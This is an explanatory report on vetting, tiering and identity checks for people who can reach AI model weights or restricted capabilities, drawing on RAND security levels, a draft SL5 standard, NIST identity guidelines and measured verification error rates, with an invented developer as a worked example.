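# Vetting and Access Control for People Who Operate AI Systems

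## Who operates an AI system, and what checking them can achieve

Organizations use vetting and access control to decide who may work with an AI system more closely than the public can, confirm their identities, limit what each person can do, and check afterwards that the limits held. These people include engineers who maintain a model, outside security researchers who get a version with fewer restrictions, and hospital or police staff who rely on an AI tool in their daily work.

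An *operator* is a person whose access lets them run, change, supervise or copy an AI system beyond what an ordinary member of the public can do. An engineer who can edit a free chatbot's standing instructions is an operator, but someone who only chats with it is not. Because the definition compares operators with the public, who counts as an operator can change when a developer publishes a model. RAND (2024), a US research organization that studied how to protect AI models from theft, notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has released it to everyone. A hospital that runs such a model still has operators, because the public cannot change the hospital's instructions to it or read the patient records it works on.

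Much of what follows concerns two things an operator may be able to reach, model weights and safeguards. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Training them is expensive. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. *Safeguards* are measures to keep a model from doing harmful work, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring for abuse. A thief who runs the model on his own machines is not subject to the developer's filters and monitoring.

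### Three groups of operators

A developer's own staff and contractors have the most access to its AI systems. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an analysis of how AI companies should screen foreign employees, describes internal models as typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. Some employees test a model's weapons or cyberattack capabilities, and a few could move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

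The most familiar danger is an operator who acts maliciously. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer, alleging that he moved trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while he had secret ties to AI companies in China. Operators can also be coerced. RAND describes recruiters who persuade an employee to copy one file as a trivial favor, then threaten to report him unless he continues. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for, and may tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that they want to slow it down.

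Stolen credentials give an outsider the same reach as an insider, meaning a person who can do harm through access that an organization legitimately gave them. Attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to breach the US government's personnel office, and RAND says the breach affected tens of millions of background-check forms. Errors can also expose information without an attacker. The press first learned of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos through a security lapse that exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm.

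Outside customers who get restricted capabilities have more limited access. A developer may withhold a capability from the public, such as finding flaws in other people's software, and offer it to selected outsiders through a *trusted access program*. These customers usually use the model over a network and never hold the weights. They can have the model do work that the public version would refuse or could not do. A dishonest customer could use this for attack instead of defense, and an attacker could steal a careless customer's login.

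Approving a customer also differs from approving each person who will use the system. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos in April 2026. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. His estimate is a guess, but a plausible one, and it means a few dozen approvals can create thousands of operators whom the developer has never vetted individually.

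The leak that followed seems to have come through one of Anthropic's own contractors, not through the outside customers for whom the model was reserved. Members of a private Discord chat reportedly got into Mythos on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for the contractor and partly because they guessed where the model was located. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's environment, The Next Web reported.

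Operators also include the staff of organizations that use an AI system. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, lists triaging calls to emergency services, interpreting X-rays, analyzing crime data and selecting recruits as tasks that organizations already give to AI. A dispatcher who supervises a triage system may be able to override its ranking of a call. An administrator may be able to rewrite the system's instructions or connect it to more records. These staff rarely have access to a model's weights, but some customers run a model on their own premises, where their administrators may hold a copy.

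The harm in this group falls mostly on the people whom the system serves or describes. A police clerk who takes bribes, or whose family has been threatened, could use an AI tool to collect everything the force holds on a witness. A thief with the clerk's password could do the same. A tired dispatcher could accept a wrong ranking without checking it. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, a precedent from outside AI, the Justice Department accused two Twitter employees of passing private information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. By the department's account, the employees' jobs at Twitter gave them the access they needed.

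### From application to departure

Dana, an invented applicant, wants a job on the team that keeps an AI company's models running. The company starts with *identity proofing*, which establishes that the identity she claims exists and belongs to her. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the standard on this subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks the work into steps. The checker first narrows the claimed identity to one person, then confirms that Dana's passport is genuine and its details accurate, and finally confirms that the passport is hers, for instance by comparing her face with the photograph.

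In *personnel vetting*, a company judges whether it can trust someone with particular access. Martin and Mercer divide trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Competence matters because a well-meaning engineer who misconfigures a server can expose the same files that a thief would want.

Next the company decides what Dana may do, a step called *authorization*. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each person gets only the access that the present task needs, so Dana may restart servers and read error logs but may not copy weights. The company opens an account for her and ties a physical security key to it. She signs in with the key each morning. This is *authentication*, the check that the person signing in is the one whom the company proofed earlier. The definition in NIST's *Glossary* requires only that the person prove possession and control of the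 key or other authenticator bound to the account, so somebody who steals Dana's key and learns her PIN can pass.

While Dana works, the company records what her account does and looks for anything odd. This *monitoring* lasts as long as she stays. Some of the vetting has to continue too, because most known insiders, according to Martin and Mercer, turned after they had joined. Deliberate infiltrators are less common. When Dana changes teams after two years, someone must remove her old permissions, or she will hold both sets.

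When she resigns, the company ends her access (*revocation*) by closing her account, cancelling her key and changing any shared password she knew. It cannot take back what she remembers. RAND points out that an engineer can remember a model's architecture, but not the weights of a frontier model, which fill terabytes. Some months later, someone outside her team conducts an *audit*, comparing the records with the company's rules to check whether the account closed on her last day and whether she ever held a permission that her job did not justify.

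| Link | Question to settle | Who can pass and still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Does the claimed person exist, and is this applicant that person? | A spy who applies under her own name |
| Vetting | Can the organization trust this person with this access? | An honest recruit who takes a bribe three years later |
| Authorization | What may this person do? | An engineer who misuses a permission that her job requires |
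| Authentication | Does the person signing in control this account's key? | A thief with the key, or the owner under threat |
| Monitoring | What is this account doing? | Someone whose theft looks like ordinary work |
| Revocation | Has access ended along with the need for it? | A leaver who remembers the design |
| Audit | Did the other controls work as the rules require? | A thief who finishes before the auditor arrives |

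Passing one check is weak evidence about the next. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Better proof of her identity would not have stopped her, since her recruiters had appealed to her views on US policy in Central America. Conversely, a company may judge an employee's character correctly and still lose its files to someone who steals her password.

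The chain combines practices from three older fields. The duty to *know your customer* (KYC), by identifying customers and assessing their risk before serving them, comes from banking. Temoshok and colleagues cite the financial industry's Customer Identification Program as a standard case in which regulation requires identity proofing. Personnel vetting is modeled on government security clearances. Just Security explains that US agencies grade positions by the damage the holder could do and investigate accordingly. Authentication, least privilege and access logs come from computer security, and RAND places all three at SL1, the lowest of its five levels of protection. The borrowed practices vary in quality. Martin and Mercer, who write from the personnel side, call their field immature compared with cyber security and say that many of its practices have little empirical evidence behind them.

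### What identification can do

An organization that knows who its users are can exclude people, deter and trace misuse, and enforce bans, none of which it can do with anonymous users. Users whose identities are known may still be unsafe.

The most obvious use of checking is to exclude people. A developer that knows its applicants can compare their names with government lists and its own records of past abuse, and turn some of them away. Knowing who its users are also lets it avoid excluding more people than necessary. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Just Security, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. But a name check catches only people who already have a record,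 so it would miss an insider who had none when the company checked and became malicious after joining.

Just Security states that logging deters misuse. The claim is reasonable, because an engineer who knows that every query is logged under her name has a reason not to misuse the system. However, the article does not measure the effect, which presumably depends on whether staff believe that anyone reads the logs. It should be weak for someone whose family has been threatened, and close to nil for a thief using another person's account.

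The purpose that Temoshok and colleagues put first is tracing a set of activities to a single known individual. Their example of an action that needs such accountability is changing the rate at which a dam releases water. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be disabling a safeguard or exporting a copy of the weights.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a criminal case that depended on evidence of this kind. OpenAI found a hidden recorder on September 30, 2026. Camera footage placed one of its engineers near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to enter it. The complaint also cites his searches in a workplace tool for meeting rooms and calendars. The FBI arrested him on October 9. The charge remains unproven, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights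 or source code. Identification let investigators name a suspect within days, although it had not kept the recorder out of the room. Shared accounts remove this benefit because the log then identifies only a team.

Anonymous access fails most visibly when a provider tries to ban someone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rival laboratories that collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own. They buy access through resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts, and whenever Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. The reseller loses only the banned account. If every account required proof of identity, the ban would apply to a person, and each replacement would require another real person or a convincing forgery. Finding 20,000 of those is far harder than registering 20,000 email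 addresses. A reseller with money can still pay real people to open accounts in their own names, and those people would pass the identity check honestly.

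## Deciding which access needs vetting, and how much

An AI developer cannot vet every employee as closely as it would vet someone who can copy its best model. Close vetting costs money, delays hiring and intrudes on private lives, and most jobs carry too little power to justify it. The developer therefore ranks positions by the damage their holders could do, as US agencies do, and vets people accordingly. It starts from the position because it can look up what a job lets someone do but can only estimate an applicant's character.

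The work has five steps:

1. List the assets worth protecting and the powers that people hold over them.
2. For each power, estimate the worst harm that one holder could do alone.
3. Count the holders, including anyone who could grant the power to themselves.
4. Take the power away from people who can do their jobs without it.
5. Give each position a tier that matches the most dangerous power it still carries.

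### Powers, harms and attackers

The list of access that needs vetting starts with the model's weights and includes every route to them. RAND counts three kinds of interaction as sensitive: opening the weights directly, working on code that can open them, and changing any code or setting that affects the system's security. An engineer who maintains the permission system therefore belongs on the list even if she has never touched a model. Because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, the list also covers access to every place that might hold one, such as research servers and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. A forgotten copy on a poorly protected server could be stolen however well the developer guards the rest.

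Most people with a given kind of access will never misuse it, so the estimate of harm should be based on the worst that someone could do with it. The estimate should be higher when the developer could not undo the damage or would not notice it in time. For example, a developer can turn a disabled filter back on but cannot recall stolen weights. Requiring a second person to approve each copy of the weights limits what one dishonest employee can do alone, so the job may need less vetting if she cannot bypass the approval.

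How strict the vetting should be also depends on whom the developer wants to stop. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe a system that can probably defeat a certain class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reproduces the resources that RAND assigns to each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Their rough resources |
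|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
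| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's scale doesn't cover insider threats until SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer can meet the SL2 benchmark and still have almost no defense against its own staff. At SL3, RAND calls for a background check on every employee and closer, repeated screening of those who can reach the weights. At SL4, it calls for two separate programs. One covers everyone with access to internal systems. The other is stricter and covers those with direct access to the weights, and it is modeled on the US program for people who work with nuclear weapons.

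*Closing the AI Security Gap* roughly estimates that frontier AI companies now operate at about SL3. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together AI developers, data-center operators and security specialists, also says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5. If these assessments are right, leading developers can most usefully compare themselves with the SL3 benchmark today. RAND offers its benchmarks as a way to calibrate security and warns against treating them as a standard that a company can certify itself against.

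### How many people should reach the weights

RAND becomes more specific about numbers as the levels rise. At SL1 it asks only that access go to relevant groups of employees, and at SL2 it still allows the whole relevant development team. The appendix to its report sets three limits at SL3:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out.
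- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

RAND sets no lower headcounts at SL4, where it adds controls such as hardware limits on the data leaving the system.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose that each holder has the same independent chance *p* of causing a theft in a given year, whether by stealing the weights or by losing a password to someone who does. The chance of at least one theft among *n* holders is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5 percent, an invented figure, the result is about 2 percent for 4 holders, 10 percent for 20 and 39 percent for 100. Real holders differ, and someone trying to recruit an insider will look for the most vulnerable, so a large group may be more dangerous than the formula suggests.

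The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of this conflict, because many people who now have full access need only some of what it lets them do. For example, a researcher who adjusts a model's behavior can send data through the model and receive results without being able to read the weights.

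Researchers who need more freedom can run any code on a server that releases little data. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. One thief would then need more than 80 years to extract a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), but fifty researchers working together would need 20 months. A thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file. Fifty researchers could then extract it in two months. The quota therefore protects the weights only if few people have one, and RAND gives 50 accounts as an example of a hard limit. RAND also allows 100 people output-limited access, which seems inconsistent with that limit unless half of them have no quota.

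RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so this work can't be done through an interface. People who use these tools would have to move to an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave, which costs more and is harder to extend to a large team. If a developer skips this expense, the number of people who can copy the model will depend more on its researchers' tools than on its security policy.

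### A tier for every position

The task force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), extends this sorting to a company's entire workforce. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass a capability threshold set by the developer. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians, the few people entrusted with the model weights. The company reviews each designation every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly.

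Employees take on more obligations as the level rises. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel and acknowledge that some actions need a second person's approval. Custodians at SenL-5 follow special protocols and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Background checks and monitoring also become more intensive with each level.

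The draft standard describes only the two ends of the scale. The exact boundaries are in a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the task force dates to November 2025. The standard cites an address for it on the task force's website, but it is unconfirmed whether the public can read it. Most of the difficult decisions fall in the middle of the scale. Using the standard alone, one developer could place a research job at SenL-2 and another could place the same job at SenL-4, and an outsider could not tell which was wrong.

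One rule in the draft also makes it hard to keep the top level small. Every terminal on the protected network must be in a hardened area called a Red Zone, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 holders may enter unescorted, and everyone else, including SenL-4 holders, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit. But researchers are supposed to do their daily work on this network. Read literally, the rule means a developer must either have SenL-5 holders escort researchers all day or raise many of those researchers to SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues call the document a preliminary draft and expect to refine it. They also leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state without a government's help.

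### Knowledge outside the weights

A vetting tier based on access to weights will miss a researcher who cannot open them but knows how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge *algorithmic insights*, meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who acquired two years of secret improvements could match a model's performance with an eighth of the computing power, but would still need enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the improvements.

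Insights are much harder to confine than weights. A training method may exist as code on a laptop, as a page in a design document and in its inventors' memories. It may also be short enough to pass on in conversation, which the limits on data flow that protect a terabyte of weights can't prevent. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

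Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a second scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, alongside the security levels for weights. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Applying this to personnel means giving each position two ratings, one for the weights it can reach and one for what its holder will know, and setting the tier by the higher rating. A research director with no access to weights could then rank above an engineer who can run limited code on them. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research among the assets that need protection, but their stated criterion for sensitivity levels refers only to covered models and infrastructure.

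A company can divide an insight into parts so that few people know the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this *compartmentalization* the central principle of their scheme. They write that at ISL4 and ISL5 a company may have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and they expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. Compartments can also fail if an AI coding assistant with access to the entire codebase reveals a restricted technique to an employee who has no permission to see it. A count of the people with access to the technique should therefore include everyone who can query that assistant.

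The ranking of the dangers relies largely on the judgment of 20 experts, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. The experts ranked human intelligence first, a category that includes recruitment and casual talk at conferences. They also judged that even an amateur could exploit a former employee, so for some research positions the worst harm remains possible long after the job ends.

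### An invented developer

Northmere, an invented AI developer, has 1,000 staff and 200 contractors. When it counted the people who could copy its weights, it found 46, because everyone who had ever helped to run a training job had kept administrator rights. Sixteen of them still needed to run experiments on the weights, and they now use an output-limited interface. Another 26 needed only the results. The remaining four kept the ability to copy the weights. Northmere then sorted all its positions into five tiers, which it had to define itself.

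| Tier | What a holder can reach | Worst harm one holder could do | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office systems and released models | Leak ordinary business records | 900 |
| 2 | Unreleased models with safeguards on; the code of one project | Leak a single technique | 220 |
| 3 | Research results from many projects; models with fewer safeguards; the servers that run them | Leak a complete training method, or use a model in an attack | 60 |
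| 4 | The weights, through the output-limited interface; the code that protects them | Steal weights slowly, or plant a weakness for someone else to use | 16 |
| 5 | Copies of the weights and the keys that decrypt them | Take the whole model at once | 4 |

There are 180 contractors in tier 1 and 20 in tier 2. Dana, who wants to restart servers and read error logs, has applied for a tier 3 position. At Northmere, 4 people can copy the weights, well below RAND's SL3 maximum of 20.

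An engineer wants a colleague to compare two training runs. She lets a group account read the folder that holds them, and the group happens to include everyone in tier 3. The folder also holds checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during training. Anyone who can read a checkpoint can copy it, so 60 more people now have a tier 5 power. The number of people who could take the model has risen from 4 to 64, more than three times RAND's limit. A review of job titles alone would miss this because no one has changed jobs.

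Northmere could vet all 60 as custodians. If each person required four interviews, one with the employee and three with people who know her, that would take 240 interviews. The earlier formula suggests that this would be a poor use of effort. With 64 holders and a 0.5 percent risk each, the yearly chance of a theft is about 27 percent. Vetting that halved everyone's risk would lower it to 15 percent, while removing the permission takes a few minutes and returns it to 2 percent. This is why organizations should reduce the number of holders before assigning tiers. Northmere would still have to find out whether anyone copied a checkpoint while the folder was open.

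### Placing a position too high or too low

When a position is placed in too low a tier, it is usually because its power is indirect. Northmere's help desk looks like tier 1 work, since its staff mostly reset passwords and replace lost security keys. But a help-desk worker who can issue a new key for a custodian's account can sign in as that custodian. The same problem applies to an administrator who can add himself to any group, or a technician who handles backups. Northmere would do better to let only other custodians replace a custodian's key, which keeps the help desk in tier 1, than to move the entire help desk to tier 5.

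Placing positions in too high a tier also does harm. Suppose that Northmere, as a precaution, moved all 220 people in tier 2 to tier 3 and applied the SenL-3 obligations to them. The number of people who must report foreign contacts would rise from the 80 now in tiers 3 to 5 to 300. Staff with family abroad would bear most of that burden, and the security team would have to read reports from almost four times as many people, so it could more easily miss the one that mattered. RAND found that experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

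A top tier can also have too few people for its work. The draft standard requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone. If Northmere adopted that rule, its four custodians, each working 40 hours a week, could keep the area open for only 80 of the week's 168 hours. A server that failed on a Saturday night might have to wait until Monday. Under that pressure, someone is likely to share a credential or let a technician in without the proper checks, so the developer would be safer with a few more properly vetted custodians.

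Managers see the effects of excessive vetting every week, when candidates withdraw and projects stall. They may not learn that a position's tier is too low until something goes missing. This imbalance probably pushes tiers down over time, which is a good reason to have someone outside the team that wants the access set them. When it is unclear which of two tiers a position belongs in, the higher one is right if the possible harm is permanent, as with stolen weights, and the lower one is usually better if the company can reverse the harm quickly.

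### Grading outside users

Outside customers hold no position in the company, so a developer needs another way to grade them. *Differential access*, a 2025 strategy for AI models with hacking skills, bases access on how dangerous the capability is and what kind of defender is asking for it. The strategy is meant to give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers.

The developer promotes access to modest capabilities, perhaps by publishing the model or offering incentives to companies that build security products with it. It manages access to riskier ones by checking who its customers are, favoring those whose work protects many others, and monitoring what they do. It denies access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, with exceptions for a select few. The developer rates defenders on how securely they could use the tool and how much of society depends on them. A major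 software supplier rates well on both and might get a capability that a small business would not.

The two ratings can also conflict. Lives depend on a small hospital, but it may have no staff who could keep a powerful hacking tool safe. Under differential access, such an organization can benefit from the tool without having direct access to it. A security company might use the model on the hospital's behalf, or the model's owner might run simulated attacks against the hospital's network and report the weaknesses. Researchers have a similar arrangement when they use interfaces that let them work on weights they cannot copy.

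The argument for giving more defenders access is that refusing them does not stop attackers, who may steal a model, build their own or use a published one that is nearly as good. This argument is weaker the further the restricted model is ahead of anything an attacker could get, so a developer should check the size of that lead before relying on it. Differential access also grades whole organizations, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's Mythos release, in which a few dozen approvals may have given thousands of people access. A developer could ask each customer which positions will use the capability and how many people hold them, then cap that number, as RAND caps the number of people who can access the weights.

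## Establishing that a person or organization is who it claims to be

A cap on the number of people who use a capability does little if customers can share a login, or if someone the developer has banned can return under a new name. Identity proofing and authentication guard against both. NIST sets detailed rules for them in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which it revised in July 2025 as Special Publication 800-63-4. US federal agencies must follow the guidelines, and private companies can choose to adopt them.

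### From a claimed name to an account

Dana, the invented applicant for a tier 3 job at Northmere, first gives details that identify her, which Temoshok and colleagues call *core attributes*. They normally include her full name, date of birth and an address or phone number, and they must include a government identifier such as a passport number. Northmere should collect only what it needs to tell her apart from everyone else it deals with.

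Northmere then examines her documents, which the guidelines sort into three strengths:

- *Fair* evidence comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to confirm the holder's identity, as a bank does when it opens an account.
- *Strong* evidence, such as a driver's license, also carries a photograph or another biometric, and a publicly accountable body oversees the issuer.
- *Superior* evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries the issuer's digital signature, which software can verify.

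If Northmere cannot read the chip, the passport counts only as strong evidence. Northmere also compares Dana's details with a reliable record, such as the issuer's database, unless a valid digital signature already confirms them.

Software or a trained employee can then compare her face with the passport photograph. Temoshok and colleagues also allow methods that don't compare faces, such as mailing a code to the address in her records and asking her to return it. This helps people without a smartphone, but a relative who opens her mail could also return the code.

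Finally, Northmere opens an account and binds an authenticator, such as a security key, to it. It also sends a notice to an address it has already confirmed, so that Dana would find out if someone else had used her name. The notice explains how to dispute the result.

The guidelines grade proofing by *identity assurance level* (IAL) and sign-in by *authentication assurance level* (AAL). An organization chooses the two separately.

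| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of evidence, online or in person | A password is enough |
| 2 | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair, online or in person | Two factors, with at least one option that resists phishing |
| 3 | The same evidence as level 2, but on site with a trained agent, who also takes a biometric sample to keep | A key that cannot leave its hardware, plus a PIN, password or biometric |

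IAL3 adds little burden for employees who already come to an office, so Northmere could reasonably require it, along with AAL3, for all 80 people in tiers 3 to 5. Outside customers may live in dozens of countries, so IAL2 is the practical choice for most of them, and the developer has to accept the error rates of online checks.

### Keys and account recovery

Suppose that Northmere checks Dana's identity in person and then gives her only a password. She might tell a colleague the password, reuse it on another site or type it into a fake sign-in page. However careful the identity check was, Northmere's systems will treat anyone who enters the password as Dana and log that person's actions under her name.

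A hardware security key avoids this by never revealing its secret. When Dana signs in, Northmere's server sends a fresh random number. She enters her PIN and touches the key, which then signs the number. The server checks the signature against the public key it stored when she enrolled. The signature works only for the site where she registered the key, so a fake page cannot use it to sign in to the real site. A thief who copied the server's database would find only public keys, which cannot sign anything.

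Temoshok and colleagues require this kind of protection at AAL3. They exclude synced passkeys, which are sign-in keys that a cloud service copies between a person's devices, because a key that can be copied can leave its hardware. AAL3 sessions must end within 12 hours, and the guidelines recommend ending them after 15 minutes without activity. These time limits reduce how long someone else could use an unattended computer.

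Dana will eventually lose her key. If the help desk replaces it for anyone who knows her birthday and employee number, an attacker who learns both can take over her account. Recovery links a person to an account again, just as the original proofing did, so it should be at least as strict. At IAL3, Temoshok and colleagues have the checker keep the applicant's biometric sample partly for this purpose. Northmere could ask Dana to come in with her passport, compare her face with the stored sample, and notify her through her existing contact details before issuing a new key.

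Strict recovery is practical only if people rarely need it, and the guidelines encourage each user to register at least two authenticators. If 5 percent of Northmere's 1,200 staff and contractors lose a key each year, giving each person only one key would lead to 60 recoveries a year. If each person kept a second key in a separate place, and losses were independent, about three people a year would lose both. The second key costs far less than the time the other 57 recoveries would take.

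### Verifying an organization

The NIST guidelines cover only human beings, so a developer needs other checks when a company applies for access. The developer has to find out whether the company exists, who controls it, and whether the person applying is authorized to act for it.

The developer can look up the company's legal name, address and registration number in an official register. A match shows that the company legally exists but gives little information about what it does. The developer should ask more questions about a new company with no filings, staff or customers.

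Ownership can run through several companies. If a holding company owns 60 percent of an applicant, and one woman owns 51 percent of the holding company, her indirect share of the applicant is 0.60 × 0.51, or about 31 percent. Yet she controls the applicant because she can outvote the other owners at both levels. US rules require banks to identify people who own 25 percent or more of a company and also one person who controls it. AI developers would benefit from asking about control too.

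Developers can easily overlook whether an applicant has authority to request access for a company, because the company may be real and she may work there. An email address at the company's domain shows only that she has a mailbox there. To check her authority, the developer could call an officer named in the company register, using a number the applicant did not supply, and ask whether the company wants the access.

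OpenAI has announced that organizations must verify themselves before they can use its latest models. The research firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected that developers would have to show a government photo ID and prove their affiliation, and that OpenAI would tie each developer to one organization. This would make it harder for a person dismissed by one customer to reappear under another, although Forrester was only predicting OpenAI's reasons.

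### Anthropic's published process

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for individuals and organizations. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, temporary paper IDs or digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses. Persona Identities, an outside verification firm, collects and holds the images.

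Someone applying on behalf of an organization must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic does not list ownership records or proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the organization among its requirements. It may check these by other means, but the listed items alone would show only that the organization is registered and that a real person applied in its name.

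Anthropic says that users may see the identity check when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for safety and compliance reasons. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes a spokesperson who described a narrower use, saying that the check applies to a small number of cases where activity suggests fraud or abuse. Most users therefore probably have not had their identities verified.

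A driver's license and a selfie would reach only IAL1 on NIST's scale, because IAL2 requires either a second piece of evidence or one that NIST rates as superior. A passport would qualify for IAL2 if Persona verified the signature on its chip. Anthropic does not claim to meet a NIST level, and IAL1 may be adequate for an ordinary account. But a developer that used the same process to control access to its most dangerous capabilities should ask for stronger evidence.

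### Measured error rates

An identity check can accept an impostor or refuse a genuine person. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured both errors in commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the error rates varied greatly between parts of the process.

Software that matches a selfie to a document did best. *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that 10 of 16 systems met all of the department's minimum thresholds. Three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users. *Liveness* checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera, did worse. Only one of 12 systems that analyze an ordinary selfie met the threshold for catching fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.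 That system let through 1.7 percent of fakes and refused fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users.

Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that document checks did worst. One product rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of fraudulent ones. Only one of seven products met the thresholds for both errors. In *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, the vendor Microblink reports that its own product had a false acceptance rate of 0.88 percent and a false rejection rate of 3.15 percent. These results fit the description of the product that met both thresholds.

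| Check | NIST limit on false acceptance | NIST limit on false rejection | Systems that met the DHS thresholds for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 of 16 |
| Liveness (ordinary selfie) | Below 7 percent | None | 1 of 12 |
| Document | 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 of 7 |

A buyer should put the most effort into choosing the document check. Face matching shows only that the applicant resembles the photograph on a document, so even an excellent match is weak evidence of identity if the document is false.

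Liveness tests measure how well a product detects fakes presented to a camera, such as a printed photograph or a mask. Separate tests are needed for images and videos that software has generated or altered. Temoshok and colleagues require verification providers to measure how many forged images their tools miss and to give clients the figures on request. They set no limit on misses, and they warn that current defenses cannot address every case. A developer should therefore ask for this figure before buying a product, even if its liveness score is good.

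### Whole systems and demographic differences

Genuine applicants have to pass every check, so refusals accumulate. A process that barely met NIST's limits for documents and faces would refuse 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or about 11 percent, of genuine applicants if the errors were independent. Liveness errors would add to this. DHS also evaluated 3,024 combinations of products, and SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46 percent of genuine users. Fewer than 1 percent of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is a government contractor that offers independent testing and uses these results to promote it, but tests of complete systems also found high refusal rates.

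*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) had 3,991 people try five complete systems on their own phones. The best system refused 10.5 percent of genuine users and the worst refused 53.1 percent. The true rates may be higher, because the results exclude people who gave up partway through.

Some systems also treated groups differently. One refused 15.8 percent of users overall, but it refused Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones at rates above 21.3 percent, the highest rate that Fatima and colleagues attributed to chance. Those groups were refused at a rate at least a third higher than the average. NIST allows a group's biometric error rate to be at most 25 percent worse than the overall rate, which would be 19.75 percent here. The comparison is rough because the NIST rule covers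 only the biometric software, while the study measured the entire process. The best system showed no group difference beyond chance, so buyers do not have to accept such gaps.

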